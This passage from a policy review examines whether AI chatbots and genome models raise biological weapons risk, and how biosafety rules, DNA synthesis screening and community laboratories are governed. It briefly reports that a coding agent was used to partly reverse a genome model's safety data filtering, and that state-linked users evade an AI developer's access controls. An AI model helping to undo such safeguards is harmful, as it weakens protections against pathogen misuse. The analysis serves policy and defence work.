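Neither difference was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

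So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to complete the sequence. At the actual success rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The low success rate is more reassuring because the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory, materials and safety training, which a novice working alone would have to find. However, five people completed the sequence in eight weeks with no AI and no teacher.

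In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged the idea that missing hands-on skill explained the failures. Their reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used chat records and laboratory notebooks to examine one step, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the chatbot group with the right choice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a chatbot. Only 29 had started the practical work with a plan that could succeed, and 12 of them succeeded. That is a success rate at the bench of about 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

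They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. Nobody can confirm a larger benefit from old transcripts, because better advice might only move the failures to a later step. Even so, the trial is weak evidence about current chatbots. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on their group's laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and that a novice's inexperience is a weak safeguard.

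The trial provides even less evidence about specialised models, because its participants were beginners using chatbots. The most likely users of a genome model are trained biologists who already have a laboratory. Testing may be a bigger obstacle for them than skill. Hie's team could try hundreds of designs on dishes of bacteria, but someone designing a human pathogen would have no comparably quick and safe way to find the few that worked.

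AI agents could weaken the distinction between expert and non-expert users, because an agent can now operate biological models for someone who doesn't understand them. In a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, reported by Bettelheim and Owens, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of a bioweapon or will within three years. The main threat they saw was that less skilled people and states could try to make one. These are informed opinions, and there is still little laboratory evidence to support them.

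### Leaving out data and vetting users

*Developing guardrails for AI biodesign tools*, a report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, distinguishes guardrails built into a model from limits on who may use it. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open version of ESM3 built in a guardrail by leaving certain viral and other pathogen sequences out of the training data. A model trained without these sequences should be worse at predicting or designing them. The method suits small groups because it costs little and needs no staff after release.

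The weakness of data filtering is that anyone with the weights can later train the model on the missing data. An AI engineer on Righetti's team with no background in biology used a commercial coding agent to partly reverse Evo 2's filtering in a weekend, for about $760. The team judged the immediate risk to be low because other public models were already better at the relevant tasks. The improvement on viruses held back for testing was also not statistically significant. Still, the result suggests that filtering mostly delays the recovery of the filtered capabilities, and that better coding agents will shorten the delay.

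The alternative is to keep the weights private and vet the users. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* describes a managed-access framework in which a developer would rate each tool's risk, set tiers of access to match, and check that applicants are legitimate. But Epoch AI found that only 3.8% of biological models are available solely through a controlled interface, while 23% have open weights.

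Vetting can also fail. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic concluded that researchers linked to hostile states routinely get round its access controls. A university lab has far less money and staff for this work than Anthropic, but it would have to host the model, check identities and watch for misuse, probably on a grant that pays for none of it. A shared service run by a university consortium or a funder seems more realistic than asking each lab to build its own.

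Righetti and colleagues also favour a tiered system in which researchers would need accreditation and approval to use the most worrying new datasets, especially those on variants of viruses from families likely to cause pandemics. This could work for unpublished measurements, but it can't withdraw sequences that are already in public archives.

### Accidents among well-meaning groups

All these safeguards mainly target people who intend harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026) argues that assessments of AI and biology have focused on deliberate misuse and given too little attention to accidents. Laboratory accidents have long happened in both legitimate research and weapons programmes. AI is helping more people attempt more ambitious experiments, which may increase the total number of accidents even if each experiment becomes somewhat safer. For example, if the number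 of experiments tripled and the accident rate per experiment halved, there would be 50% more accidents.

GovAI is particularly concerned about "grey zone" actors, such as under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers with no biosafety staff. Their intentions are harmless or unclear, and they work at the edges of the usual safety rules or outside them. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial completed safety training before starting laboratory work, and their laboratory was properly equipped. A group that learns its methods from a chatbot and works in a rented room may have neither safety training nor proper equipment.

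The argument is still largely a forecast. GovAI's summary gives no count of accidents that AI has caused, and AI might prevent some by catching mistakes in a plan or by replacing experiments with predictions. GovAI also accepts that accidents usually do less damage than deliberate attacks. It presents biosafety as a foundation for other defences and says that catastrophic misuse still requires separate measures. It argues for doing both because they overlap, since safety training, near-miss reports and physical containment also make it easier to notice unauthorised work.

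It recommends four first steps:

- Developers of the riskiest biological models would give access only to users with a biosafety certificate or similar assurance.
- A central registry would collect incidents and near misses that involve AI.
- Insurers, grant-makers and investors would check a group's biosafety standards.
- Self-driving laboratories, in which software plans experiments and robots carry them out, would follow containment standards and halt for review under set conditions.

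The certificate would make little difference now because few developers control access to their models. Checks by funders and insurers could start sooner and would apply to a university lab or start-up whatever the size of its model. They wouldn't cover a hobbyist who buys their own equipment and has no insurance.

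## How does biosafety regulation reach a small laboratory?

Governments have regulated risky work in biology laboratories for about fifty years, but a laboratory's size has rarely determined whether the rules apply. They usually apply when a laboratory takes public money, holds a listed organism, does a certain type of work or buys certain materials. In the United States, they apply mainly to laboratories that take public money, so a privately funded one can often modify microbes, or grow bacteria that make people ill, without any federal agency knowing that it exists. Canada and Britain base their main rules on the organism and the work, so a start-up there has much the same obligations as a university.

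### Rules that follow public money

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, first issued guidelines on genetic engineering in 1976. The current version covers recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that someone has joined together, copied or made chemically. An institution that receives any NIH support for such research must follow the guidelines in all its research of that kind, including projects that NIH doesn't fund, according to *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, a section of NIH's grant terms.

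A university researcher who uses a private foundation's money to put new genes into a disease-causing bacterium still needs her university's approval if colleagues there have NIH grants for genetic engineering. If she moves the experiment to her own company, and the company takes no NIH money, the NIH Guidelines no longer apply. Many companies follow them voluntarily, but NIH can only suspend or end funding, or require an institution to get its approval in advance, and neither penalty matters to a company without NIH funding.

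An institutional biosafety committee does most of the oversight within a covered institution. It has at least five members, two of whom must have no other connection with the institution. Before riskier experiments begin, the committee checks whether the procedures, staff and facilities are adequate. Since June 2025, institutions have had to publish its minutes. A small university can run such a committee, but a three-person start-up would have to recruit outsiders or pay for the service.

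The committee starts from the organism's risk group. Risk Group 1 organisms don't make healthy adults ill. Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable, Group 3 organisms cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable, and Group 4 organisms cause serious or lethal disease that usually has no treatment. The committee then chooses one of four biosafety levels, which are combinations of working practices, equipment and building design. Level 1 work is done on an ordinary laboratory bench, while Level 4, the strictest, is for pathogens such as Ebola virus.

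Risk groups and biosafety levels often match, but the level also depends on the experiment. Dengue virus is in Risk Group 2 and researchers may grow it at Level 2, but NIH recommends stricter containment for infecting animals with it. A biosafety level is a standard of work, not a licence, and no federal agency licenses every Level 3 laboratory. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that no agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had.

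Even at institutions with NIH funding, the Guidelines apply to modified or synthetic genetic material but not to unaltered natural pathogens. In August 2026 NIH proposed a replacement that would close this gap. According to a comparison published by NIH (2026), the draft covers natural agents that cause human disease, toxins, and most genetically modified cells and organisms, but drops modified plants. It would let one or a few committee members approve some lower-risk work, which should help institutions with few staff. The new policy would still be a condition of NIH funding, so it would not cover a company without that funding. Comments closed on October 19, 2026.

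### Federal policy since May 2025

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which concerns "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that could make a biological agent more harmful. In the order, the White House accuses the previous administration of allowing such work with too little oversight. An earlier policy on risky pathogen research was due to take effect the day after the signing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, and the order told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days.

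*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bars federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct agent. If an experiment only has the potential to produce such an outcome, an independent federal body must review it before an agency can fund it. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the policy as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an assessment of consequences.

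Assessing an experiment's possible consequences can catch dangerous work with an organism that nobody thought to list, but it is harder than checking a list because researchers have to predict what might happen. Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). A small institution may have nobody experienced in making such predictions. If it takes federal money for life sciences and proposes work that could have dangerous consequences, it must set up a review body of at least five experts with no conflict of interest.

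The ban covers only federally funded research. A university that receives federal life-science funding must look for dangerous gain-of-function work paid for by others and report it to its main federal funder every year, but the policy only "strongly encourages" the university to stop it. Institutions with no federal funding have no duties under the policy. It encourages them to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that failure to do so may affect their chances of getting federal money later, which could influence a start-up that hopes for a government grant. The U.S. Government concedes in the policy's first footnote that stopping all such research would take new legislation.

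The policy also exempts most purely computational work. A team can train a biological AI model, or use one to design a new form of a virus, without breaking the funding ban. The exception is a project involving a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Otherwise, the restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to physically make a design that meets the definition. Federal officials will monitor developments in AI and biology, but the policy gives them no new power over models.

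Much of this is not yet in operation. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their detailed instructions. Until NIH's instructions are ready, research it has flagged as potentially dangerous gain-of-function work remains on hold, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

### Rules that follow the organism

The select agent rules are the main exception to the American practice of regulating biosafety through funding. They cover a list of microbes and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, and govern the possession, use and transfer of anything on it (Federal Register, 2009). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the scheme. A laboratory must register before it obtains a listed agent, the FBI checks the people who will have access, and federal inspectors visit the laboratory. Knowingly keeping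 a listed agent without registration can be a crime for a university, a company or an individual at home.

The July 2026 policy left these rules in place. They are strict, but many organisms that cause serious disease are not on the list. The bacterium that causes ordinary tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and a private laboratory can hold it without registering as a select agent laboratory. A list also works poorly for new organisms. A team that designs a virus unlike anything listed may not have to register it, however dangerous it turns out to be.

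Canada's rules have the same trigger but apply much more widely. Under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, anyone who handles, stores, produces, imports or transfers a pathogen in Risk Groups 2 to 4 needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, regardless of who funds the laboratory. There are some exceptions, such as pathogens still in a patient's body. The Act lists pathogens in its schedules, but it also covers unlisted ones that fit the risk-group definitions.

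A licence holder must appoint a biological safety officer and report certain accidents, and the agency can inspect the premises. Applicants who plan to do research must explain how they will manage biosafety and biosecurity risks. People who handle the most security-sensitive agents also need a security clearance. Work limited to Risk Group 1, such as modifying baker's yeast, needs no licence under the Act. This exemption is sensible as long as a group can tell when its modifications have made a harmless organism harmful.

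### Rules that follow the work

American workplace law applies to private laboratories, but only if they have employees. Employers must protect staff from recognised serious hazards, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has a specific standard for work with human blood and the viruses it can carry, such as HIV. California's workplace regulator also requires laboratories that handle certain airborne pathogens to have a biosafety plan. These rules don't generally protect unpaid volunteers or an owner who works alone. They also don't require a laboratory to register before it opens, so an inspector may first hear of it through a complaint or an injury.

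A local government can add its own requirements. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has regulated genetic engineering within the city since 1977 and requires private companies as well as universities to follow the NIH Guidelines. A private company doing this work in Cambridge would therefore need a permit. Most American towns have no similar rules.

In Britain, the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 require anyone who plans to modify organisms in a laboratory, or to use modified ones there, to assess the risks and get advice from a genetic modification safety committee. They must also notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, before first using the premises for this work. The assessment puts each activity involving microbes into one of four classes. A laboratory can begin Class 1 work, which poses little or no risk, once the regulator has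 acknowledged the notice for the premises. It must notify the regulator of each Class 2 activity separately, and it needs written consent for Class 3 and 4 work.

A British start-up that modifies harmless yeast must tell the regulator where it is, though a Canadian one doing the same work doesn't need a pathogen licence. Britain covers natural pathogens under separate rules, which require employers to notify the regulator before they first use agents from Groups 2 to 4. The table compares four laboratories under the main national biosafety rules.

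| Laboratory | United States | Canada | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| University with NIH grants modifies harmless yeast | NIH Guidelines, with many exemptions | No pathogen licence | Notifies premises |
| Privately funded start-up does the same | No NIH duties | No pathogen licence | Notifies premises |
| Private company grows natural *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections | Workplace law; no select agent registration | Licence | Notifies first use |
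| Private company keeps Ebola virus | Select agent registration | Licence and security clearances | Notifies safety and security authorities |

The American rules treat the first two laboratories differently although their work is identical. The British rules impose some duties on both, and even the lightest, a notice and a risk assessment, gives the regulator an address to visit. The US government has no such address for many private laboratories. An American community laboratory that takes no federal money relies largely on the voluntary norms of amateur biologists.

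### Control through DNA suppliers

Most laboratories order synthetic DNA online from specialist companies. A government can therefore reach thousands of buyers, including laboratories it has never heard of, through a much smaller number of sellers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts how private companies began working out how to prevent misuse after chemists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002.

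A supplier uses software to compare the requested sequence with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks the buyer's name, institution and address. If the software flags the order, staff must find out whether the buyer has a legitimate reason for it. The Center for Health Security (2025), at Johns Hopkins University, set out these steps in its guide to an earlier federal framework. Showing a legitimate reason could be awkward for a small group, because an independent researcher may have only a website and a rented room to point to, without the department and biosafety committee that a university virologist has.

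For years, suppliers screened voluntarily. Some belong to an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. *Sequence Screening*, a page published by the supplier Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, describes the group as developing a standard protocol. The federal government added voluntary guidance, most recently in HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). A supplier that screens carefully bears the cost and may lose customers to one that doesn't screen.

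The Biden administration tried to correct this by restricting buyers. Under its 2024 framework, which ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* summarises, researchers with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened orders. But suppliers certified their own compliance. The May 2025 order required officials to revise or replace the framework, and the White House issued its successor on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

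The new policy still applies through federal funding but replaces self-certification with outside checks. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers, which must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) with a system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, adds that suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework initially had suppliers check sequences in windows of 200 nucleotides, according to the Center for Health Security.

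The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. A new machine must not run a job unless a verified screening system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes this as an advance on the 2024 framework, which covered only the sale of the machines. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

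Suppliers can still sell unscreened DNA to private buyers. Many will probably screen everyone because running two systems is inconvenient, but a company with only private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. The table shows who would have to act under each scheme.

| Scheme | Who has a duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry protocol | Suppliers that choose to join | In use |
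| 2024 federal framework | Federally funded buyers; suppliers certify themselves | Replaced |
| November 2026 policy | Federally funded buyers; suppliers that want their business | Takes effect in phases until October 2027 |
| Cotton–Klobuchar bill | All suppliers selling to US customers | Not passed |

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in the last row, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would also provide for audits and for tests in which experts try to get dangerous orders past the screening. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing a letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*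 (2026). The current Congress ends in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. NTI wants the next Congress to combine the proposals from both chambers, and to have NIST test screening systems against AI-designed sequences, which may not resemble any known pathogen.

Universal screening would still leave gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, includes several objections to the November policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that a buyer could split an order into pieces too short for the policy to cover and spread them among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that researchers can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly. All three still see value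 in screening, and Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

Suppliers can also be abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel screening efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that American conditions for market access could spread screening without a treaty. A foreign company that wants American university customers would have to meet the American standard, but a company that sells only elsewhere would not. Britain's own guidance, published in 2024, asks suppliers to screen but doesn't compel them.

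### The horsepox experiment

In 2016 the virologists David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta recreated horsepox, a virus that scientists believe has disappeared from nature. They worked with Seth Lederman, head of the small American drug company Tonix, which wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. The team ordered the genome from a commercial supplier as ten large pieces of DNA. The work took about six months and cost roughly $100,000. PLOS ONE published it in January 2018.

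Horsepox isn't known to be dangerous to people, but it is a close relative of smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions before vaccination eradicated it. Critics worried that the team had demonstrated a route to recreating smallpox. The biosecurity researcher Gregory Koblentz argued that the benefits were too weak to justify that risk, because safer smallpox vaccines already existed and the CDC held a natural sample of horsepox. Evans replied that the experiment only confirmed what experts should have expected since the poliovirus work in 2002, and that governments needed to face it.

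The researchers worked at a large university in a country that licenses pathogen work. By their account, they consulted the federal regulators, who did not require special approval. The supplier's customer was a well-known poxvirus expert with an obvious professional reason for the order. A World Health Organization advisory committee later suggested that the authorities might not have fully appreciated the project's significance.

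Canada's licensing system was designed mainly to make sure that laboratories contain pathogens safely. The dispute over horsepox was about whether anyone should recreate the virus and publish the result, and nobody suggested that it had escaped. A laboratory can pass every inspection even if nobody is responsible for deciding whether its experiments should be done or published.

The July 2026 American policy addresses this, at least for public money. Recreating an extinct agent is one of the seven outcomes it covers, so an agency couldn't fund a similar project if it judged that the work could seriously harm society. But a company paid for much of the horsepox work. If that company paid a federally funded American university to do the same work today, the university would have to report it, but the policy wouldn't forbid it. If the company had no federal funding and did the work in its own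 laboratory, it wouldn't have to report it.

### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside she found people working in an unlicensed laboratory, with freezers, chemicals and around a thousand mice. The operator, a company called Prestige Biotech, was connected with the sale of COVID-19 and pregnancy tests. Labels on some of the thousands of containers named infectious agents, including HIV and the malaria parasite.

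Most of the controls described above depended on someone telling the authorities that the laboratory existed. The laboratory had no NIH grant, so it didn't need a biosafety committee. California's workplace rules probably applied, since the company had staff, but they didn't require it to register its laboratory. Screening DNA orders would also have helped little, because a laboratory can obtain common pathogens without synthesising them.

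The select agent rules would have applied if the company had held any agent on the list. CDC inspectors visited in 2023 and reported no select agents, but they relied largely on labels and did not test the samples. A House of Representatives committee criticised the decision not to test, particularly because some containers had no readable label and witnesses described a freezer marked "Ebola". The city later had the materials destroyed, so nobody can now find out what they all contained. Federal prosecutors charged the operator in October 2023 with selling unauthorised medical tests and lying to officials, but neither charge concerned keeping pathogens.

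A licensing law like Canada's would have made more difference after Harper went inside the laboratory than before. It wouldn't necessarily have led officials there sooner, because a company that ignored local permit requirements might well have ignored federal licensing too, and a regulator can't inspect a laboratory it doesn't know about. But according to the House committee, local officials then struggled for months to get federal help. If Canada's rules had applied in Reedley, keeping those pathogens without a licence would itself have been an offence, and one agency would have been clearly responsible for dealing with it.

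## How has community biology been governed, and how well has it worked?

Community laboratories have mostly governed themselves. They decide who can join, review members' projects and get advice from volunteer experts. Few serious accidents have come to light, and the laboratories' rules may be part of the reason. But there are also few members, they do mostly low-risk work, and they rarely have to report an accident to anyone.

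### Who uses a community laboratory

A community laboratory is a shared biology laboratory that is open to the public and operates outside universities and companies. The first in the United States, Genspace, opened in Brooklyn in 2010. An online directory now lists 64 worldwide. Members take classes, make art, build cheap equipment or try out an idea for a company. In 2013 membership cost roughly $85 to $100 a month. The laboratories often buy second-hand equipment or build their own. Hobbyists designed a $600 kit version of a DNA-copying machine that normally cost more than $2,000.

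*Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013), written for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, reports a survey of 359 amateur biologists, 19% of whom had a doctoral-level degree. About 46% used a community laboratory and 26% worked at home at least some of the time, but only 8% (23 people) worked solely at home. Almost all worked with organisms that need only Biosafety Level 1. Twelve of the 210 people who answered the question had used Level 2 organisms in the previous two years, mostly human cell lines.

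The survey probably missed many of the people who most worry regulators. Grushkin and colleagues recruited through DIYbio.org's message board, online forums and community leaders, so someone who worked alone and avoided those channels might never have heard of the survey. They estimated they had reached 8–12% of the community, but they based their estimate of its size partly on the number of DIYbio.org subscribers.

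A later survey has similar limits. *Envisioning grassroots science* (Eireiner, 2025) uses 2021 survey responses from 152 people, at a time when the main online group had around 5,000 members. For a companion paper, *Make your own laboratory* (2025), Eireiner interviewed 23 practitioners in Canada, Britain and Germany, and she acknowledges that people with home laboratories may be underrepresented.

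Community laboratories normally have a contract with a waste company and colleagues who can notice a mistake, while someone experimenting at home usually has neither. Community laboratories also advertise their addresses because they need members, unlike an unlicensed business such as the one in Reedley, which hides its laboratory.

### Codes of ethics and laboratory rules

DIYbio.org, founded in 2008 to support amateur biologists, organised congresses in London and San Francisco in 2011. Each congress drafted a code of ethics. Both codes call for openness, education and peaceful purposes, and their only provision on safety is "Adopt safe practices". The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from European Congress* also calls for people to remain accountable for their actions. Neither code defines a safe practice or appoints anyone to decide whether a member has broken the code. According to *DIYbio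 Code of Ethics*, a page on DIYbio.org's current site, nobody has formally revised either draft since.

Not everyone supported the codes, either. A critic whose notes appear on diyhpl.us (2011) objected that a few regional groups meeting in private couldn't speak for a community that existed mainly online. The movement was also divided over caution itself. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* describes Meredith Patterson's 2010 *Biopunk Manifesto*, in which she accepted that researchers are responsible for their work but rejected the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against a possible harm before anyone has proved it.

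Individual laboratories have more practical power because they can refuse to let someone in. At Genspace, the directors assessed each new member and project for safety. If they lacked the expertise, they consulted an outside committee of professors and biosafety officers. According to Kuiken's *DIYbio*, this committee, recruited in December 2011, also checked that work followed the NIH Guidelines. BioCurious, in Silicon Valley, requires everyone who uses its wet laboratory, including trained biologists, to take a safety orientation. Its safety committee can approve, change or reject a request to use an organism that isn't on its approved list, according to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*.

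These rules resemble a university's biosafety review, but the reviewers are often friends of the people they review, and the laboratory depends on members' fees. A landlord or insurer could provide an independent check by making safety rules a condition of a lease or policy, but there is little published evidence that they do. In Eireiner's interviews, British organisers talk about landlords mainly because of rising rents.

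### Advice from experts, iGEM and the FBI

In January 2013 DIYbio.org launched a free service called Ask a Biosafety Expert. Anyone could submit a question online, and a panel of volunteer professionals would discuss it and publish an answer. Bobe (2013), in *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, wrote that the service had taken more than a year to set up and began with three experts. In a typical reply, the panel advised someone who wanted to work alone to use only organisms from the lowest risk group and to follow Biosafety Level 1 practices.

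The service ran for several years before it closed. Jason Bobe, DIYbio.org's co-founder, gave no explicit reason in the closure notice, *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, but he invited foundations interested in supporting a similar programme to get in touch, which suggests that lack of money was at least part of the reason. He also wrote that the experts often knew little about the questioner's workspace. This is a serious limitation, because an experiment that is safe in a laboratory with a sterilising machine can be unsafe in a kitchen.

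The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), in which mostly student teams design organisms, has more leverage because teams want to compete. It requires them to describe their safety measures and to get permission for organisms and parts that aren't on an approved list, and it can disqualify teams that break the rules. Kolodziejczyk and Malone (2018) report that iGEM changed its rules after a team attempted a gene drive in 2016. A gene drive is a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance would allow, so an accidental release could be hard to reverse. iGEM tightened its rules quickly, but only after a team had started the work.

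iGEM first dealt with amateurs by excluding them. In April 2009 it barred amateur teams because of concerns about safety and liability, according to *About DIYbio.org*. The decision protected iGEM, but it left those teams without its safety review. DIYbio.org responded by organising a safety working group, and iGEM later admitted community laboratories.

The FBI was more concerned with deliberate misuse. It held multi-day meetings with amateur biologists in 2011 and 2012 and paid for people to attend. By 2013, most directors of American community laboratories had a contact at the bureau, according to Grushkin and colleagues. A director worried about a new member therefore knew whom to call, and an agent who received a tip about a harmless hobbyist was less likely to overreact. But FBI agents weren't biosafety inspectors, and the meetings could reach only people who were willing to attend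 or who knew someone who did.

The table compares these arrangements with German law.

| Arrangement | Who it covers | What can happen to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 codes | People who choose to adopt them | Nothing formal |
| Project review at a community laboratory | Members | Loss of access |
| Ask a Biosafety Expert (closed) | People who asked a question | Nothing |
| iGEM safety review | Competing teams | Disqualification |
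| FBI outreach | People who took part | Nothing, unless the FBI suspects a crime |
| German genetic engineering law | Anyone who genetically modifies organisms | Fine of up to €50,000 |

### Germany's legal requirement

German law allows genetic engineering only in designated facilities, and a German authority has warned of fines of up to €50,000 for anyone who does it elsewhere, according to Brookings' *Do-it-yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement*. Even a facility at the lowest safety level needs a qualified project leader and a biosafety officer. In the United States, by contrast, a hobbyist can generally add a gene to harmless bacteria in a garage.

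Amateur biology has survived in Germany, where Eireiner found community laboratories in several cities. Most of the German practitioners she interviewed accepted the restrictions. Some said they didn't need genetic engineering because they were growing mushrooms or working on sustainable farming. The main complaint was the cost of equipping a laboratory to the legal standard. Several practitioners didn't know which state or federal office to contact, so even a strict law doesn't guarantee that regulators and amateurs talk to each other.

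By 2022 only two British community laboratories, in London and Cambridge, had given the notice that British law requires before genetic modification. Organisers mostly blamed rents and a lack of volunteers and funding rather than regulation, and some praised the regulator's guidance. Canada has been more permissive and has built relationships with amateur biologists. Its public health agency hosted national meetings for them in 2016 and 2020, and of the people Eireiner interviewed, the Canadians were the most positive about their regulator.

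None of this shows that Germany has fewer accidents, since no comparable figures exist for the three countries and many German amateurs avoid the work that the law restricts. Unlike a voluntary code, though, the law gives officials grounds to stop someone who has never joined a community laboratory.

### Does a quiet record show that self-regulation works?

In *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (2021), Lalitha Sundaram of the University of Cambridge argues that debates about regulation tend to ignore how much oversight amateur laboratories already have. She asks whether unregulated work must be unsafe, and whether regulation necessarily makes work safer. The second question is fair, since many serious laboratory accidents have happened in regulated institutions. Defenders of self-regulation point to the codes, the advice service, the laboratories' own rules and a 2019 biosafety training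 camp held with the main international association of biosafety professionals.

This is good evidence that leading members took safety seriously, but weaker evidence that they prevented accidents, because it mostly describes rules and events and doesn't compare laboratories with and without them. Much of it also comes from people who built the system. Grushkin co-founded Genspace, and Kuiken helped to organise the codes and the advice service. Sundaram's research centre, CSER, has expressed more concern elsewhere. Its *Submission of Evidence for the UK’s Biological Security Strategy* welcomes amateur biology's contribution to science but warns that its open and relatively unregulated nature creates "substantial safety and security concerns".

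Low-risk work could explain much of the good safety record. If a member spills harmless yeast, nobody gets ill, whether or not the laboratory has a good safety committee. The committee may deserve credit for keeping dangerous organisms out, but many members had no interest in using them.

How much an accident-free record shows also depends on how many people were working and for how long. Suppose 4,000 amateurs, the top of Grushkin and colleagues' estimate, worked for five years without a serious accident. If each spent a tenth of a full-time scientist's hours in the laboratory, their combined experience would be 2,000 full-time years. Under a standard statistical rule, when no events occur in N years of activity, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/N. Here that is 3/2,000, or roughly one serious accident every 670 full-time years. At that rate, a large research university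 could have several serious accidents a year. The calculation also assumes that every serious accident became public.

Accidents can easily stay hidden. An American community laboratory that uses harmless organisms and has no employees or federal funding generally has no duty to report them. In 2017 a government laboratory in the German state of Bavaria tested gene-editing kits that an American company sold to hobbyists and found contamination with disease-causing bacteria. European health officials judged the risk to users to be low, but hobbyists could hardly have detected the contamination themselves.

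The COVID-19 pandemic was a better test of voluntary oversight, because thousands of people wanted to work on a dangerous virus. Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform for open science, attracted many of them. Within weeks of starting its COVID-19 programme in 2020, it had a ten-member biosafety board and 15 pages of guidelines. Some members wanted the board to approve or reject projects. Most preferred to only advise, partly because they doubted amateurs would accept their authority and partly because they feared legal liability if an approved project hurt someone.

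JOGL had some influence through its small grants, since applicants had to agree to follow the guidelines. Nine of 12 project participants interviewed later knew about the guidelines, and eight of those nine had received a grant. None mentioned using the guidelines. Some projects involved only software, and most never reached a stage where biosafety mattered. The few that did tended to have experienced biologists in charge.

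In late 2020, a group that had published instructions for a homemade COVID-19 vaccine, which its members tested on themselves, asked about joining JOGL. JOGL's leaders spoke with the group informally and didn't admit it. Some of them later said the guidelines had made it easier to refuse. But JOGL could only keep the group off its own platform. Such a refusal protects a community's reputation but doesn't make the excluded group any safer, and it may cut the group off from people who could have advised it.

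*Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*, a legal review, notes that some critics want binding rules but concludes that the current framework "appears to be adequate at this time". That seems reasonable for laboratories whose members use harmless organisms. But their record isn't evidence that self-regulation could handle more dangerous work, because they have hardly ever done such work.

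### Who paid for it

Volunteers provided most of the labour. British organisers told Eireiner that they ran their laboratories on top of a day job and were responsible for regulatory paperwork, equipment, events and training. Some groups became what members call "zombie spaces", which still appear active online but don't answer messages. Both regulators and would-be members complained about this. A laboratory's safety arrangements can therefore lapse without anyone deciding to end them.

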